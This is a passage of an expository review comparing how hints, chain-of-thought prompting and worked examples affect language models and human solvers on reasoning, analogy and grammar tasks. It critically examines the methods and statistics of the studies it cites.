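Older experiments found small gains too. In *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners*, Gendron, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) showed models a few lists of numbers before and after an unknown transformation and asked for a program that performs it. Their "hint" was a worked example, consisting of another problem of the same type and its correct program. One hint raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 30.1% to 35.5%, and further hints added nothing. With 250 problems, that 5.4-point gain may be due to chance. GPT-4's score did not change significantly. Gendron and colleagues concluded that the models understood the task but could not find the rule.

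In *Give me a hint*, Agrawal, Singla and colleagues (2024) tested hints with real content on 100 problems from each of seven topics in a collection of competition mathematics. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a hint for each problem after seeing the question and the final answer. With these hints, the average score of 11 models rose from 53.6% to 56.2%. Because Gemini had seen the answers, some hints may have given away more than a direction to try.

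The effect varied by type of model. Closed commercial models rose from 66.9% to 71.9%, and models specially trained in mathematics rose from 61.8% to 64.9%. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, fell from 53.9% to 51.0%. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the fall to base models' weakness at following instructions. A hint helps only if the solver treats it as advice about the problem, and a base model may treat it as more text to continue.

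### How chain-of-thought prompting works

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose the question is how much change a family of five gets from $50 if each ticket costs $8. If asked for only the answer, the model has to produce "10" straight away. If it first writes that five tickets cost $40, that figure becomes part of the text it works from, and only one subtraction remains.

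*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes two main forms of step-by-step prompting. Wei and colleagues introduced the first in 2022 because models did poorly on simple arithmetic word problems. They put a few example problems with written-out solutions in the prompt, and the model imitated the format. The user had to write new examples for each kind of task. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" improved results on many benchmarks, although often by less than examples written for the task. Early on, these methods helped large models but could make small ones perform worse.

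Even then, the technique did not help with everything. When Gendron and colleagues tried it on their abstract reasoning problems, GPT-4's score fell from 51.4% to 47.6% on list transformations and from 69.7% to 59.6% on a multiple-choice pattern test in words. But GPT-3.5-Turbo improved from 22.6% to 30.2% when it had to write the missing pattern itself. The models could describe their steps fluently, but the steps often contradicted the examples they were given.

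### What "think step by step" still adds

Researchers measure the benefit of chain-of-thought by subtracting a model's score when it answers directly from its score when it reasons first. But many models now write out their reasoning even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that the direct score then already includes some of the benefit. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing prevented models from reasoning when asked to answer directly.

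They compared two kinds of direct answer. For the requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer, without any working. For the forced answer, they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens, which leaves no room to reason. They ran both with 29 open models, some larger ones and Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship that they used with its built-in reasoning switched off. Qwen4-Max was the most accurate model on both mathematics benchmarks, and its gains from chain-of-thought looked like this:

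| Questions | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 2.7 points | 16.0 points |
| School mathematics | 1.4 points | 6.1 points |
| Logic and language | 8.0 points | 16.2 points |

The first row uses 398 questions and the other two use 100 each. On the competition problems, Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions although the prompt had asked for no working. If long answers benefit fully from reasoning and short ones not at all, then

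gain over requested answers ≈ gain over forced answers × (1 − share of long answers)

which gives 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points, close to the 2.7 that Ariel and colleagues measured. The smaller figure is what *asking* for reasoning adds. The larger one is roughly what reasoning itself adds, and it is still considerable. An evaluator who saw only the 2.7 points might wrongly conclude that a strong model hardly needs to reason on these problems.

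On school mathematics, some open models never gave a long answer when asked for a short one, and others always did. As a result, in about one pair of models in five, the choice of direct answer changed which model appeared to gain more from chain-of-thought. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", the models still answered at length a third of the time. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, the median gain from chain-of-thought was only 0.7 points.

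Examples in the prompt can suppress this spontaneous reasoning. When Ariel and colleagues showed the open models five school mathematics problems with only their answers, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%, and accuracy dropped by 5.7 points. When the models were forced to answer without reasoning, the same examples raised accuracy by 2.9 points. So the examples helped, but they also led the models to answer briefly, which lowered accuracy by more than the examples raised it.

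Something similar may have happened in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, where models scored 53.6% with no examples, 51.2% with five answer-only examples and 49.7% with one. That wouldn't explain why they scored even lower, 48.2%, when given a full worked solution to another problem. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the models followed the example's steps too closely when the new problem needed different ones.

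Most of the strongest models now reason before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks them to. According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch off reasoning in the current flagship models of three leading developers. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt should help such models little, because they would reason anyway. The few direct measurements, such as those on GPT-OSS-20B mentioned earlier, are consistent with this.

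Han and colleagues tried a more demanding scaffold on their brainteasers, instructing models to justify every step rigorously and to avoid guesswork and brute force. On the mathematics puzzles, o3's score stayed at 79.6% and DeepSeek-R1's rose by 3.4 points. On the logic puzzles, o3 gained 2.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.8. None of these changes is large enough to rule out chance.

### Tasks on which reasoning or a request for it lowers accuracy

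*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested models on Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the rules behind a grid of patterns and supplies the missing one. When the puzzles were presented as text with eight answer options, models whose reasoning could be switched off did considerably better without it. The benefit was inconsistent when models had to write the missing pattern themselves, or when the patterns were images. Haznitrama and colleagues think that long reasoning gives the seven wrong options more chances to mislead the model. Two of the models also reasoned for so long that they exhausted their output limits, which may have contributed. Hints about the patterns had mixed effects.

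This experiment removed the reasoning itself rather than the instruction to reason. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, cites tests of the instruction on a variety of tasks from cognitive psychology. Adding chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on these tasks, and models without built-in reasoning had a smaller drop.

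Skipping the reasoning stage can also give better results for the same number of tokens. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) describes a prompt that makes a reasoning model go straight to its solution. When the model could make many attempts and needed only one to be right, it did about as well as or better than it did with its usual reasoning, and used far fewer tokens. When both methods used similar numbers of tokens, skipping the reasoning usually did better. This is useful mainly where something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a program that checks the answer. It doesn't mean that a single answer given without reasoning is as good as one given with it.

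Telling a model to reason less can lower its accuracy. Fan and colleagues told four reasoning models to think within 8,000 tokens, as a comparison for their own method. Average accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.3 points for the largest model and barely changed for the other three. On 198 graduate-level science questions, three of the four models lost between 3.5 and 7.6 points, though the smaller losses could be noise with so few questions. The fourth model hardly shortened its reasoning, and its accuracy did not fall.

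Instructions to think *more* may still be worth including where a model decides for itself how long to reason. The guide for life scientists describes asking ChatGPT-5 to count references in two conversations. It got the number wrong when it thought for less than five seconds, and right when it thought for about 400 seconds. The guide recommends telling such models to "think hard", which gave more consistent results. Two conversations are not much evidence, but the advice makes sense. The instruction supplies no new method, and works by making the model less likely to answer too soon.

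### Hints that models write for themselves

Analogical prompting is meant to automate a step at which people often fail, thinking of a relevant source problem. The user prompts the model to recall or invent a few similar problems, write out their solutions, and then solve the new problem. This is a scaffold because the user neither supplies a source nor says which one to use. However, the model may produce an example that resembles the problem only on the surface, or solve its own example incorrectly, and then copy the mistake.

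A related technique has the model write a hint for itself. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* tested this on 18 problems, in which the model has to pick which of two stories has the same pattern of causes as a source story. In one source story, a principal takes a pay rise but refuses one to the teachers, and an angry teacher burns down the principal's office. Both possible matches involve a sailor, a captain's holiday and a dynamite attack on the captain's cabin. In the correct match, the sailor attacks because the captain is going on holiday and the crew is not. In the other, the attack comes first, out of impatience.

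The ordinary prompt required models to answer in one word. For the enhanced prompt, a model first read all three stories and wrote hints about them, which the experimenters added to the question. Each model attempted every problem 100 times.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With self-generated hints | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 74.1% | 4.0 | 1.2 |
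| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 65.3% | 74.7% | 9.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 85.4% | 91.5% | 6.1 | 1.8 |

People scored 84.7% without hints in an earlier experiment. Every model improved with hints, but whether the larger Llama model improved more than the smaller one depends on how the gain is measured. The smaller model gained more in percentage points, and the larger one gained more in odds. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because 100 attempts at each problem do not make up for having only 18 problems. A few more problems that happened to suit one model could have changed which one gained more.

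It is also doubtful that these were hints in any useful sense, because the printed example of a self-generated hint contains most of a solution. It compares the source with both candidates, explains that the first has the same motive of revenge, and notes that the events in the second seem out of order. The ordinary prompt allowed only a one-word answer, so the enhanced prompt may have helped simply by giving the models room to reason, as in the comparison with forced answers. The printed prompt for writing hints also always lists the correct story first. Lewis and Mitchell had earlier found that GPT-4 chose the correct story 89% of the time when it came first and 61% when it came second, so the order may have biased the hints towards the right answer.

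Self-generated hints can also fail in small models, and writing more is unlikely to help a model that does not understand where it went wrong. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that small models' accuracy improved less when they wrote longer hints. Harder problems might produce both long hints and poor results, but the pattern was similar in 100 examples of comparable difficulty. The long hints tended to repeat themselves, wander into unrelated statements or continue the problem text.

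### What a hint adds and what a scaffold adds

Han and colleagues tested content hints and a scaffold on the same puzzles, so their results allow a direct comparison. These are average scores across their seven models:

| Help in the prompt | Mathematics puzzles | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 53.0% | 35.8% |
| Instructions to reason rigorously | 53.1% | 37.2% |
| Hint | 55.0% | 39.3% |
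| Both | 55.6% | 39.8% |

The hint raised scores more than the instructions did on both sets, and adding the instructions to the hint raised them by about another half point. These differences are small. The baseline prompt already asked for step-by-step work, so the comparison shows only what a further scaffold adds. This is similar to using a scaffold with a current model, which reasons without being asked.

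Scaffolds such as "think step by step" have lost most of their value because models now learn during training to do what these prompts used to elicit. Reasoning itself is still as useful as before. A prompt that prevents it, for example by demanding a one-word answer from a model with no separate reasoning stage, can still lower scores by many points, and examples that show only answers can unintentionally have the same effect. Instructions that change how long current models reason also still matter.

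Content hints remain useful because a model cannot always work out what they contain by reasoning. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both still appeared to need the setters' hints on some of the harder Puzzling Stack Exchange problems. The benefit varies widely. Many single hints add almost nothing, while several hints together add perhaps 25 points on a puzzle that the model would otherwise usually fail.

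## What happens when people and models are given the same hint?

Pointer hints have raised people's solving rates by as much as 72 percentage points, while single hints on puzzles have raised models' rates by only a few. The people and the models worked on different problems and got different kinds of help, so these figures don't show who benefits more. A fair comparison requires giving both the same problem and the same hint, which few researchers have done.

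The clearest support for the idea that a hint affects a model more than a person comes from a business experiment by Puranam and colleagues. Their May 2025 preprint compared students with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* (Sen, Workiewicz and Puranam, 2026) later compared the same students with eight models. The same three researchers wrote both papers, so the two are one experiment with an extension, not two independent findings.

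### Two stories, two problems and one hint

Everyone began with two short stories. In one, a doctor solves the radiation problem by using several beams from different angles. This problem was the target in 1980, but here it is the source. In the other, shipwrecked sailors say that dolphins saved them by nudging them towards an island. Marine biologists later discover that dolphins nudge people in every direction, and that only the sailors who happened to be nudged the right way survived to tell the story. This illustrates survivorship bias, the mistake of drawing a conclusion from the surviving cases while overlooking the rest.

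Each solver then got one of two business problems. In the factory problem, a plant in a coastal city can no longer afford to bring in its supplies by sea. Neither the roads nor the railway alone can carry everything it needs, and an airport is not an option. The intended answer, as in the radiation story, is to split the supplies among several routes that meet at the factory.

In the personnel problem, a company tries a voluntary training course that employees may leave at any time. Those who finish it become 23% more productive on average. The company then makes the course compulsory for everyone, and productivity falls by 8%. The solver has to explain why. The dolphin story applies here because the people who found the course useless had presumably dropped out of the trial.

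The 199 students, from a business school in France, had three minutes to read and summarise each story and six minutes to write as many solutions as they could. Some also read a hint: "You can use one of the stories" from the summarising exercise "to solve the puzzle". This pointer hint is much like the one from 1980. Puranam and colleagues ran GPT-4 through the same sequence in 60 separate conversations, 15 for each combination of problem and hint.

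| Problem | Solver | Solved without the hint | Solved with the hint | Hint effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Students | 3 of 48 (6.3%) | 4 of 46 (8.7%) | 2 |
| Factory | GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (7%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 93 |
| Personnel | Students | 12 of 59 (20.3%) | 17 of 46 (37.0%) | 17 |
| Personnel | GPT-4 | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 15 (100%) | 7 |

On the factory problem, the hint helped GPT-4 far more than it helped people. On the personnel problem, people gained more percentage points, because GPT-4 almost always found the answer without the hint and had little room to improve. It probably didn't need the dolphin story because survivorship bias is a standard idea in statistics. The preprint's evidence that the hint helped GPT-4 more than people therefore comes from a single problem.

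The journal version added seven models to GPT-4 and ran each 16 times per combination, for 512 trials in all. Three of the eight were reasoning models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Grok 3 mini). With the hint, these three solved 60–100% of the problems, with Grok 3 mini reaching 100%. Most of the five non-reasoning models gained little on the factory problem, where they solved only 10–50% even with the hint. They did better on the personnel problem, at 20–80%. Sen and colleagues give most of these rates as ranges, so each model's exact gain is hard to determine. But some models gained about as little from the hint as the students did, and this variation is enough to rule out a simple rule that a pointer hint greatly improves a model's results but barely affects a person's.

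### Naming a story and solving the problem

The experimenters also asked solvers which story they had used, if any. That allowed them to measure matching with two quantities borrowed from the study of classifiers:

precision = claims to have used a story that fitted ÷ all claims to have used it

recall = claims to have used a story that fitted ÷ all cases in which it fitted

A solver with low precision uses stories where they don't belong. A solver with low recall misses them where they do. These are the preprint's counts for solvers who got the hint:

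| Solver and story | Claimed it where it fitted | Claimed it where it did not fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, radiation | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 15/29 = 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4, dolphins | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15/30 = 50% | 100% |
| Students, radiation | 12 of 46 | 6 of 46 | 12/18 = 67% | 26% |
| Students, dolphins | 18 of 46 | 6 of 46 | 18/24 = 75% | 39% |

GPT-4 had perfect recall, but it claimed both stories in 29 of its 30 runs. Each story fitted half of the runs, so a solver that always claimed both, without reading the problem, would also get 100% recall, with 50% precision. GPT-4's claims therefore give almost no information about which story it thought was right.

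The students were three times as likely to say they had used the dolphin story where it fitted as where it did not, a difference too large to put down to chance. For the radiation story the ratio was two to one, which could be chance with groups of this size. It is more surprising that so few students named either story. Even if nobody named both, at least 50 of the 92 who had read that they could use a story said they had used neither.

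Without the hint, GPT-4 claimed neither story in any of its 30 runs. Its precision is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined, but Puranam and colleagues record it as zero. This makes a model that made no choices look like one that made only bad choices. Sen and colleagues report near-zero precision without a hint for most of their models, and some of those scores may be low for the same reason.

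Whether solvers say they used a story is also a poor guide to whether they solve the problem. GPT-4 solved the personnel problem 14 times out of 15 without claiming to have used any story. On the factory problem, some students named the right story but didn't find the solution. The hint raised the share who named the right story from 6% to 26%, but the share who solved the problem rose by only two points. At least eight of the 12 students who picked the radiation story did not get the answer from it. On the personnel problem, both shares rose by about 17 points.

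The hint helped students with retrieval on both problems, but it didn't get them much further on the factory problem. The difficulty there seems to have been in mapping the beams onto roads and railways or in adapting the idea afterwards. Novick and Holyoak's students got stuck at a similar point with the garden method. A reader who looked only at the solving rates would conclude that people had ignored the hint, which is true of many of them but not of the 12.

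GPT-4 could name the wrong story and still be scored as correct. In one answer to the personnel problem, it offered the radiation story as an analogy for precision, since a blanket programme might not suit everyone. In one answer to the factory problem, it took the idea of carrying goods by underwater drone from the dolphin story. The instructions asked for as many solutions as possible, and a bad idea apparently did not lower the score if the intended one was also there. This scoring favours a solver that can write a long list in seconds.

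Models' low precision can also improve with a hint. The precision of the reasoning models in the journal version rose as high as 90%, close to or above the students' level. Sen and colleagues had people read the hinted responses and found that 84 of 256 misapplied a story. In these errors, the non-reasoning models often matched surface features, such as by going from "targeted beams" to "targeted training programs". The reasoning models were more likely to build a coherent argument on the wrong causes. A typical response went from splitting the beam to giving each department its own course, which is sensible advice but doesn't explain why the trial looked so good.

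People and models also made opposite errors in an experiment with no hints. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) gave 100 people and nine models riddles, along with altered versions without a trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, simply because three days have passed. Models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones, while people got 50.5% and 80.5%. The form of a riddle works like an unspoken hint that there must be a trick, and the models over-applied it much as GPT-4 over-applied the stories. But all nine models ran without extended reasoning, the condition under which Sen and colleagues found models less discriminating.

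### How far the numbers can be trusted

Only three students in one group and four in the other solved the factory problem. The 95% confidence interval for the hint's effect runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 15. On the personnel problem, it runs from roughly zero to a rise of 33 points. These results don't establish that the hint did nothing for people on the factory problem, or that it clearly helped them on the personnel problem.

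GPT-4's jump from 1 to 15 is too large to be luck, even with 15 runs in each group. But the runs are repeated samples from one model on one problem, so they establish only that this hint had a huge effect on GPT-4's answers to the factory problem. More runs on that problem would not show how hints affect other problems. The journal version covers eight models but still only the two problems, and Sen and colleagues advise caution about their confidence intervals because a model's responses are not independent of one another.

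The students also had only minutes to answer, whereas the models had no time limit. According to the preprint, students received the hint after the first six minutes and then had three more to rewrite their answers. That can't be right for the figures in the table, because the 107 students without the hint and the 92 with it add up to the full 199, so they must have been separate groups. Sen and colleagues put the hint in the instructions at the start, which fits the counts.

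The change in scoring is more worrying. For the preprint, the researchers scored each answer by hand, comparing it with a previously drawn diagram of the causes and effects in the matching story. For the journal version, they had GPT-5 measure how closely each answer followed the diagram. They report that its scores agreed with the hand scores in 82% of cases for students and up to 93% for models. If 82% is the share of students' answers scored alike, the scores differed for about 36 students, the same number as solved either problem. Yet the students' solving rates are identical in the two versions. Either the differences cancelled out in all four groups, or the journal version compares students scored by hand with models scored by GPT-5.

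The matching figures for Mistral 7B, the smallest of the eight models, are odd. Sen and colleagues report that it never correctly claimed a story but was right 80–100% of the time overall, counting the cases in which it rightly left a story unclaimed. They call this a statistical artefact. But if each story fits half the cases, a solver that never claims a fitting story is wrong at least half the time. They must have counted the models' cases differently from the students', so their precision figures for the two may not be comparable.

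These weaknesses are unlikely to overturn the main result on the factory problem. With the hint, GPT-4 solved it every time in the preprint, and even a generous estimate for the students would be around 20%. But the weaknesses do affect the size of the students' gain, which any claim that models gain more must compare with the models' gain.

### Why the students of 1980 matter here

With a pointer hint, the success rate rose from 20% to 92% among students in Gick and Holyoak's fourth experiment in 1980, and from 7% to 100% for GPT-4 on the factory problem. Each group had only 12 to 15 members, so the difference between these rises means little. The researchers did not compare GPT-4 with the 1980 students, but a short pointer can greatly improve the results of both.

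The problems were different, so this isn't a matched comparison, but it does mean that the business students' modest gains can't be taken as typical of people in general. Sen and colleagues compare their students with those in an experiment from Gick and Holyoak's 1983 paper, where 29% solved the radiation problem without a hint and 50% with one. They suggest that their own students did worse partly because they had to choose between two stories. That probably isn't the main reason, since the students in the 1980 study had three stories to choose from, and nearly all of those who got the hint solved the problem.

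Two other differences look more important. First, the students of 1980 had memorised their stories, whereas the business students had three minutes to summarise each of theirs. Catrambone and Holyoak found that a hint did little for students who had merely read one relevant story. Second, the general's plan matches the doctor's almost step for step, while the factory problem is much vaguer. Its stated goals are a new supply centre, a steady volume of supplies, uncongested roads and an unspoiled coast, and a student could write several reasonable proposals without splitting the supplies.

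The business students' gains of 2 and 17 points are therefore at the low end of the range for people, which runs from almost nothing to more than 70 points. GPT-4's two gains, 7 and 93 points, are also far apart. Because gains vary so much, the choice of problem can determine whether people or GPT-4 appear to gain more.

### GPT-3 and the radiation problem

In an earlier test, Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave the 1980 materials to a version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded GPT-4 (*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). Holyoak is the psychologist who ran the original experiments.

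Given the radiation problem alone, GPT-3 proposed placing a radioactive source in or near the tumour, which is a real treatment (brachytherapy) but not the intended answer. When it was given the story of the general and the fortress first, it proposed sending weak rays along different paths so that they met at the tumour. When asked, it could also match the general to the doctor, the dictator to the tumour and the army to the rays.

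Webb and colleagues then put the general's story between two irrelevant ones, about a pair of wine merchants and a pair of twins. GPT-3 again suggested brachytherapy, along with stereotactic radiotherapy, which it described as a high-intensity beam from outside the body. Doctors who use stereotactic radiotherapy often aim beams from many directions, so the model had named something very close to the answer without explaining why it works. When the researchers added the 1980 hint almost word for word, GPT-3 identified the general's story and gave the intended solution.

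GPT-3's sequence of results closely matches the human one, with failure among distracting stories and success after a pointer, but the evidence is thin. Webb and colleagues call the test preliminary and qualitative and print one answer for each condition, so there are no solving rates to compare with the students' 20% and 92%. The analogy may also have been in GPT-3's training data. The model could name the journal and year of the 1980 paper, although Webb and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the details. It also solved the problem when given Holyoak and Koh's less famous stories about the broken lightbulb, in both the laser and the ultrasound versions.

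GPT-3 did less well on a problem taken from a study of children. The solver has to move gumballs from a near bowl to one out of reach, using objects such as a walking cane and a cardboard tube. Children who first heard a story in which a genie pulled a distant bottle towards him with a magic staff were more likely to use the cane to pull the empty bowl closer. Given the same story, GPT-3 proposed elaborate constructions that wouldn't have moved anything. It could still identify the main correspondences between the story and the problem when asked, so Webb and colleagues put the failure down to weak physical reasoning. In that respect GPT-3 resembled the students who named the radiation story but got no further with the factory problem.

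Repeating the radiation problem with today's models would be of little use, because the answer almost certainly appears many times in their training data. This is one reason newer comparisons need new problems.

### Newer comparisons

Few studies have given people and models the same hints. Yang, Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *CREATE*, tested 25 people and 11 models on picture puzzles in which three photographs share a hidden link. For example, grasshopper, sidecar and screwdriver are all names of cocktails. People solved 22.8% of the puzzles within three attempts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 32.5% with a plain prompt and 52.5% with one that explained how the hidden meanings worked. The same explanation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.5% to 23.8%, but several weaker models got worse. When the models received the three words instead of the pictures, all 11 improved, by between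 30 and 66 percentage points. Yang and colleagues tried these variations only on the models, so it is unknown how much either change would have helped people.

*Serendipity by Design* (Liu, Dubova and colleagues, 2026) gave people and models the same help and found that it helped people more. The experiment asked 140 people and seven models to invent features for ten everyday products. Half of the tasks supplied a randomly chosen source of inspiration, such as a cactus for a backpack, and asked the inventor to turn one of its properties into a feature of the product. The other half asked the inventor to identify an unmet need and address it. One of the seven models, o3, rewrote all 2,800 ideas in the same style so that differences in writing would not influence the ratings. About ten people then rated each idea.

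People's ideas were reliably more original when they worked from a source. The models' ideas were more original than people's on average, but the sources did not help the models as a group. They helped only the highest-rated models, and only when the source was far from the product, while people benefited at almost any distance.

This counts against a general rule that help affects models more than people, but it can't settle the question for problem solving. The experiment measured rated originality rather than how often problems were solved, and it supplied a source with instructions for using it, which is much more than a pointer. The comparison group also had instructions, so Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of help rather than help with no help. And because the models started out ahead, they may have had less to gain, as GPT-4 did on the personnel problem.

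## Have people and models been given equal help in comparisons?

People who take part in an experiment nearly always get help before the first scored question. Someone explains the task, usually with a practice item, and may tell them after each answer whether they were right. This help is not usually called a hint, because everyone in the study gets it. But when researchers compare those people's scores with the scores of a language model that saw only the test items, any difference could come from ability or from the help. The imbalance can also favour the model, for instance if researchers try several prompts on it and keep the best.

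### Nested sentences

One apparent failure of language models turned out to depend heavily on this kind of help. It involved sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". Here "holds" has to agree with "man", and that pair sits between "keys" and "are", which also have to agree. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested how well 61 psychology students and a small language model of an older type matched verbs to their subjects in Italian sentences with one clause nested inside another. The model did well on the outer verb. On the inner verb of long sentences whose two subjects differed in number, it was wrong more than half the time. It stored grammatical number in very few of its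 units, and those were already holding the number of the outer subject. The students did better than chance on that inner verb, though only marginally (p = 0.028).

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, then tested four versions of GPT-2 in English. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds", in "The keys that the man holds are". Adding a three-word phrase such as "near the cabinet" lowered their accuracy to below chance for one combination of singular and plural nouns. The human data for the comparison came from the Italian students.

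Those students received a good deal of help. They knew to look for errors of grammar or meaning. Each of their two sessions began with 40 practice sentences, and after every sentence the screen showed "Bravo!" or "Peccato..." (too bad). GPT-2 got only the beginning of a sentence, and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two verb forms. Nothing in the input indicated that agreement was being tested.

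In 2023 Lampinen gave models a comparable introduction by putting a few example sentences in the prompt. Lappin (2026) reports the results for two versions of Chinchilla in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. With two examples, which contained less information than the students' instructions, the 7-billion-parameter version did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences. The 70-billion-parameter version beat people on almost all the structures. Both versions improved significantly with eight examples.

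Lampinen also reanalyzed the human results. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw a difficult structure, even after training. The feedback during the test may therefore have taught them part of the skill the test was measuring.

Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, so the difference between the two sets of model results reflects size as well as prompting. But giving the same models eight examples instead of two still helped. The students were also at a disadvantage because they saw each word for only a quarter of a second, whereas a model can draw on every earlier word in the sentence. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen, who attribute much of the models' advantage on linguistic tasks to this access to earlier words.

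The chance level also differed between GPT-2 and the students. GPT-2 had to choose between two verb forms, so guessing would give 50%. Lakretz and colleagues counted an error when a student missed a grammatical violation, and up to two-thirds of their sentences contained a violation of some kind. A student who learned from the feedback to answer "incorrect" when unsure would miss fewer than half of the violations without following the grammar. The students' narrow margin over 50% is therefore weak evidence that they could do something GPT-2 could not.

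### Harder and easier tests of the same ability

Developmental psychologists have long argued over similar problems. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, well before they can say its name. A test that required speech would miss what they know. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, predicted that extra task demands would hold back weaker models more than stronger ones, as they hold back younger children more than older ones. To check this, they tested four abilities, each in two ways.

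| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing patterns of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next, then measure the right word's probability | Measure its probability directly after the passage |
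| Recognising a grammatical sentence | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Hu and Frank ran the tests on 13 open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. They measured the gap between the two versions in log odds, or in log probability for the last-word task. The gap tended to be smaller in larger models, and this trend was statistically reliable for every ability except resisting the tempting answer. The Pythia family of models mostly showed no such trend. Hu and Frank also found the pattern within a single model, OLMo 7B, which they tested on two of the abilities at ten stages of its training. The less demanding test gave better results earlier in training.

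One explanation is that a larger model can handle the extra work of interpreting and answering a question. A small model may fail at this even when it predicts the passage itself quite well. Once a model handles the extra work easily, the question test and the prediction test measure much the same thing.

Guessing could produce part of the same pattern. The problems with a tempting answer resemble the bat-and-ball problem, and a model with no ability to solve them will almost never write the right answer. But given a choice between the right answer and the tempting one, it will pick the right one about half the time, so the measured gap would be large simply because the model was poor. Pythia's smallest version wrote no correct answers to these problems, which made its gap infinite in log odds. This objection doesn't apply to the last two rows of the table, because both grammar tests have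 a 50% guessing rate and the last-word test uses probabilities instead of counting correct answers. The trend held for both abilities, although only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046).

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on today's leading models. It needs the probability of each token, which Hu and Frank could not obtain for closed models, and they tested only base models. Yang and colleagues found that the form of a test still matters with picture puzzles, and Ariel and colleagues found the same with forced answers. Neither result shows whether such gaps are still largest for the weakest models.

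### Analogies in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, the solver might see a b c d change to a b c e and have to change i j k l in the same way. The usual answer is i j k m. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or beat people on most of these and similar problems. Critics suspected that the model was drawing on similar material in its training data, so they changed the alphabet used in the problems.

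In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. On the simplest problems, 263 people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabet became stranger and did worst with symbols. On the hardest problems, which combined three further changes such as reversed order or doubled letters, people scored 26.0% and GPT-4 19.5%.

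Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in a preprint, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, which a journal published with additional controls the next year. They argued that an altered alphabet requires the solver to count letter positions, which language models were notoriously bad at. They used an alphabet that began x y l k w b f z t and included the run q a h v g m. In one problem, q a h v changes to q a h m, and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way. Since m comes two places after v, f becomes t, and the answer is k w b t.

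In the journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) report that GPT-4 solved 21.7% of these problems without running code. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people. The preprint's error counts imply that this version solved 40 of 60 problems where the letters were one place apart and 30 of 60 where they were two apart. People scored 51.5% on the two-apart problems. GPT-4 used code without being told to, mainly to look up each letter's position, and usually explained the rule correctly when it got the answer right.

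The preprint's own comparison was unequal because GPT-4 without code had to give only its answer, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length first. The controls in the journal version address most of this. Reasoning without code improved GPT-4's score but left it well below people, and GPT-4 with code scored 22.5% when the researchers told it not to run code. GPT-4 also correctly gave the distance between two letters of the scrambled alphabet only 10.8% of the time, which supports the claim that it had difficulty counting.

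### Did the code remove an obstacle or supply the ability?

Lewis and Mitchell deny that these problems require counting. A solver needs to know only which letter follows b, not b's position in the alphabet. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time, even in altered alphabets, and the preceding letter at least 97% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell also object that the inventors of these puzzles meant to exclude arithmetic, so that the puzzles would test general analogy-making rather than skill with numbers.

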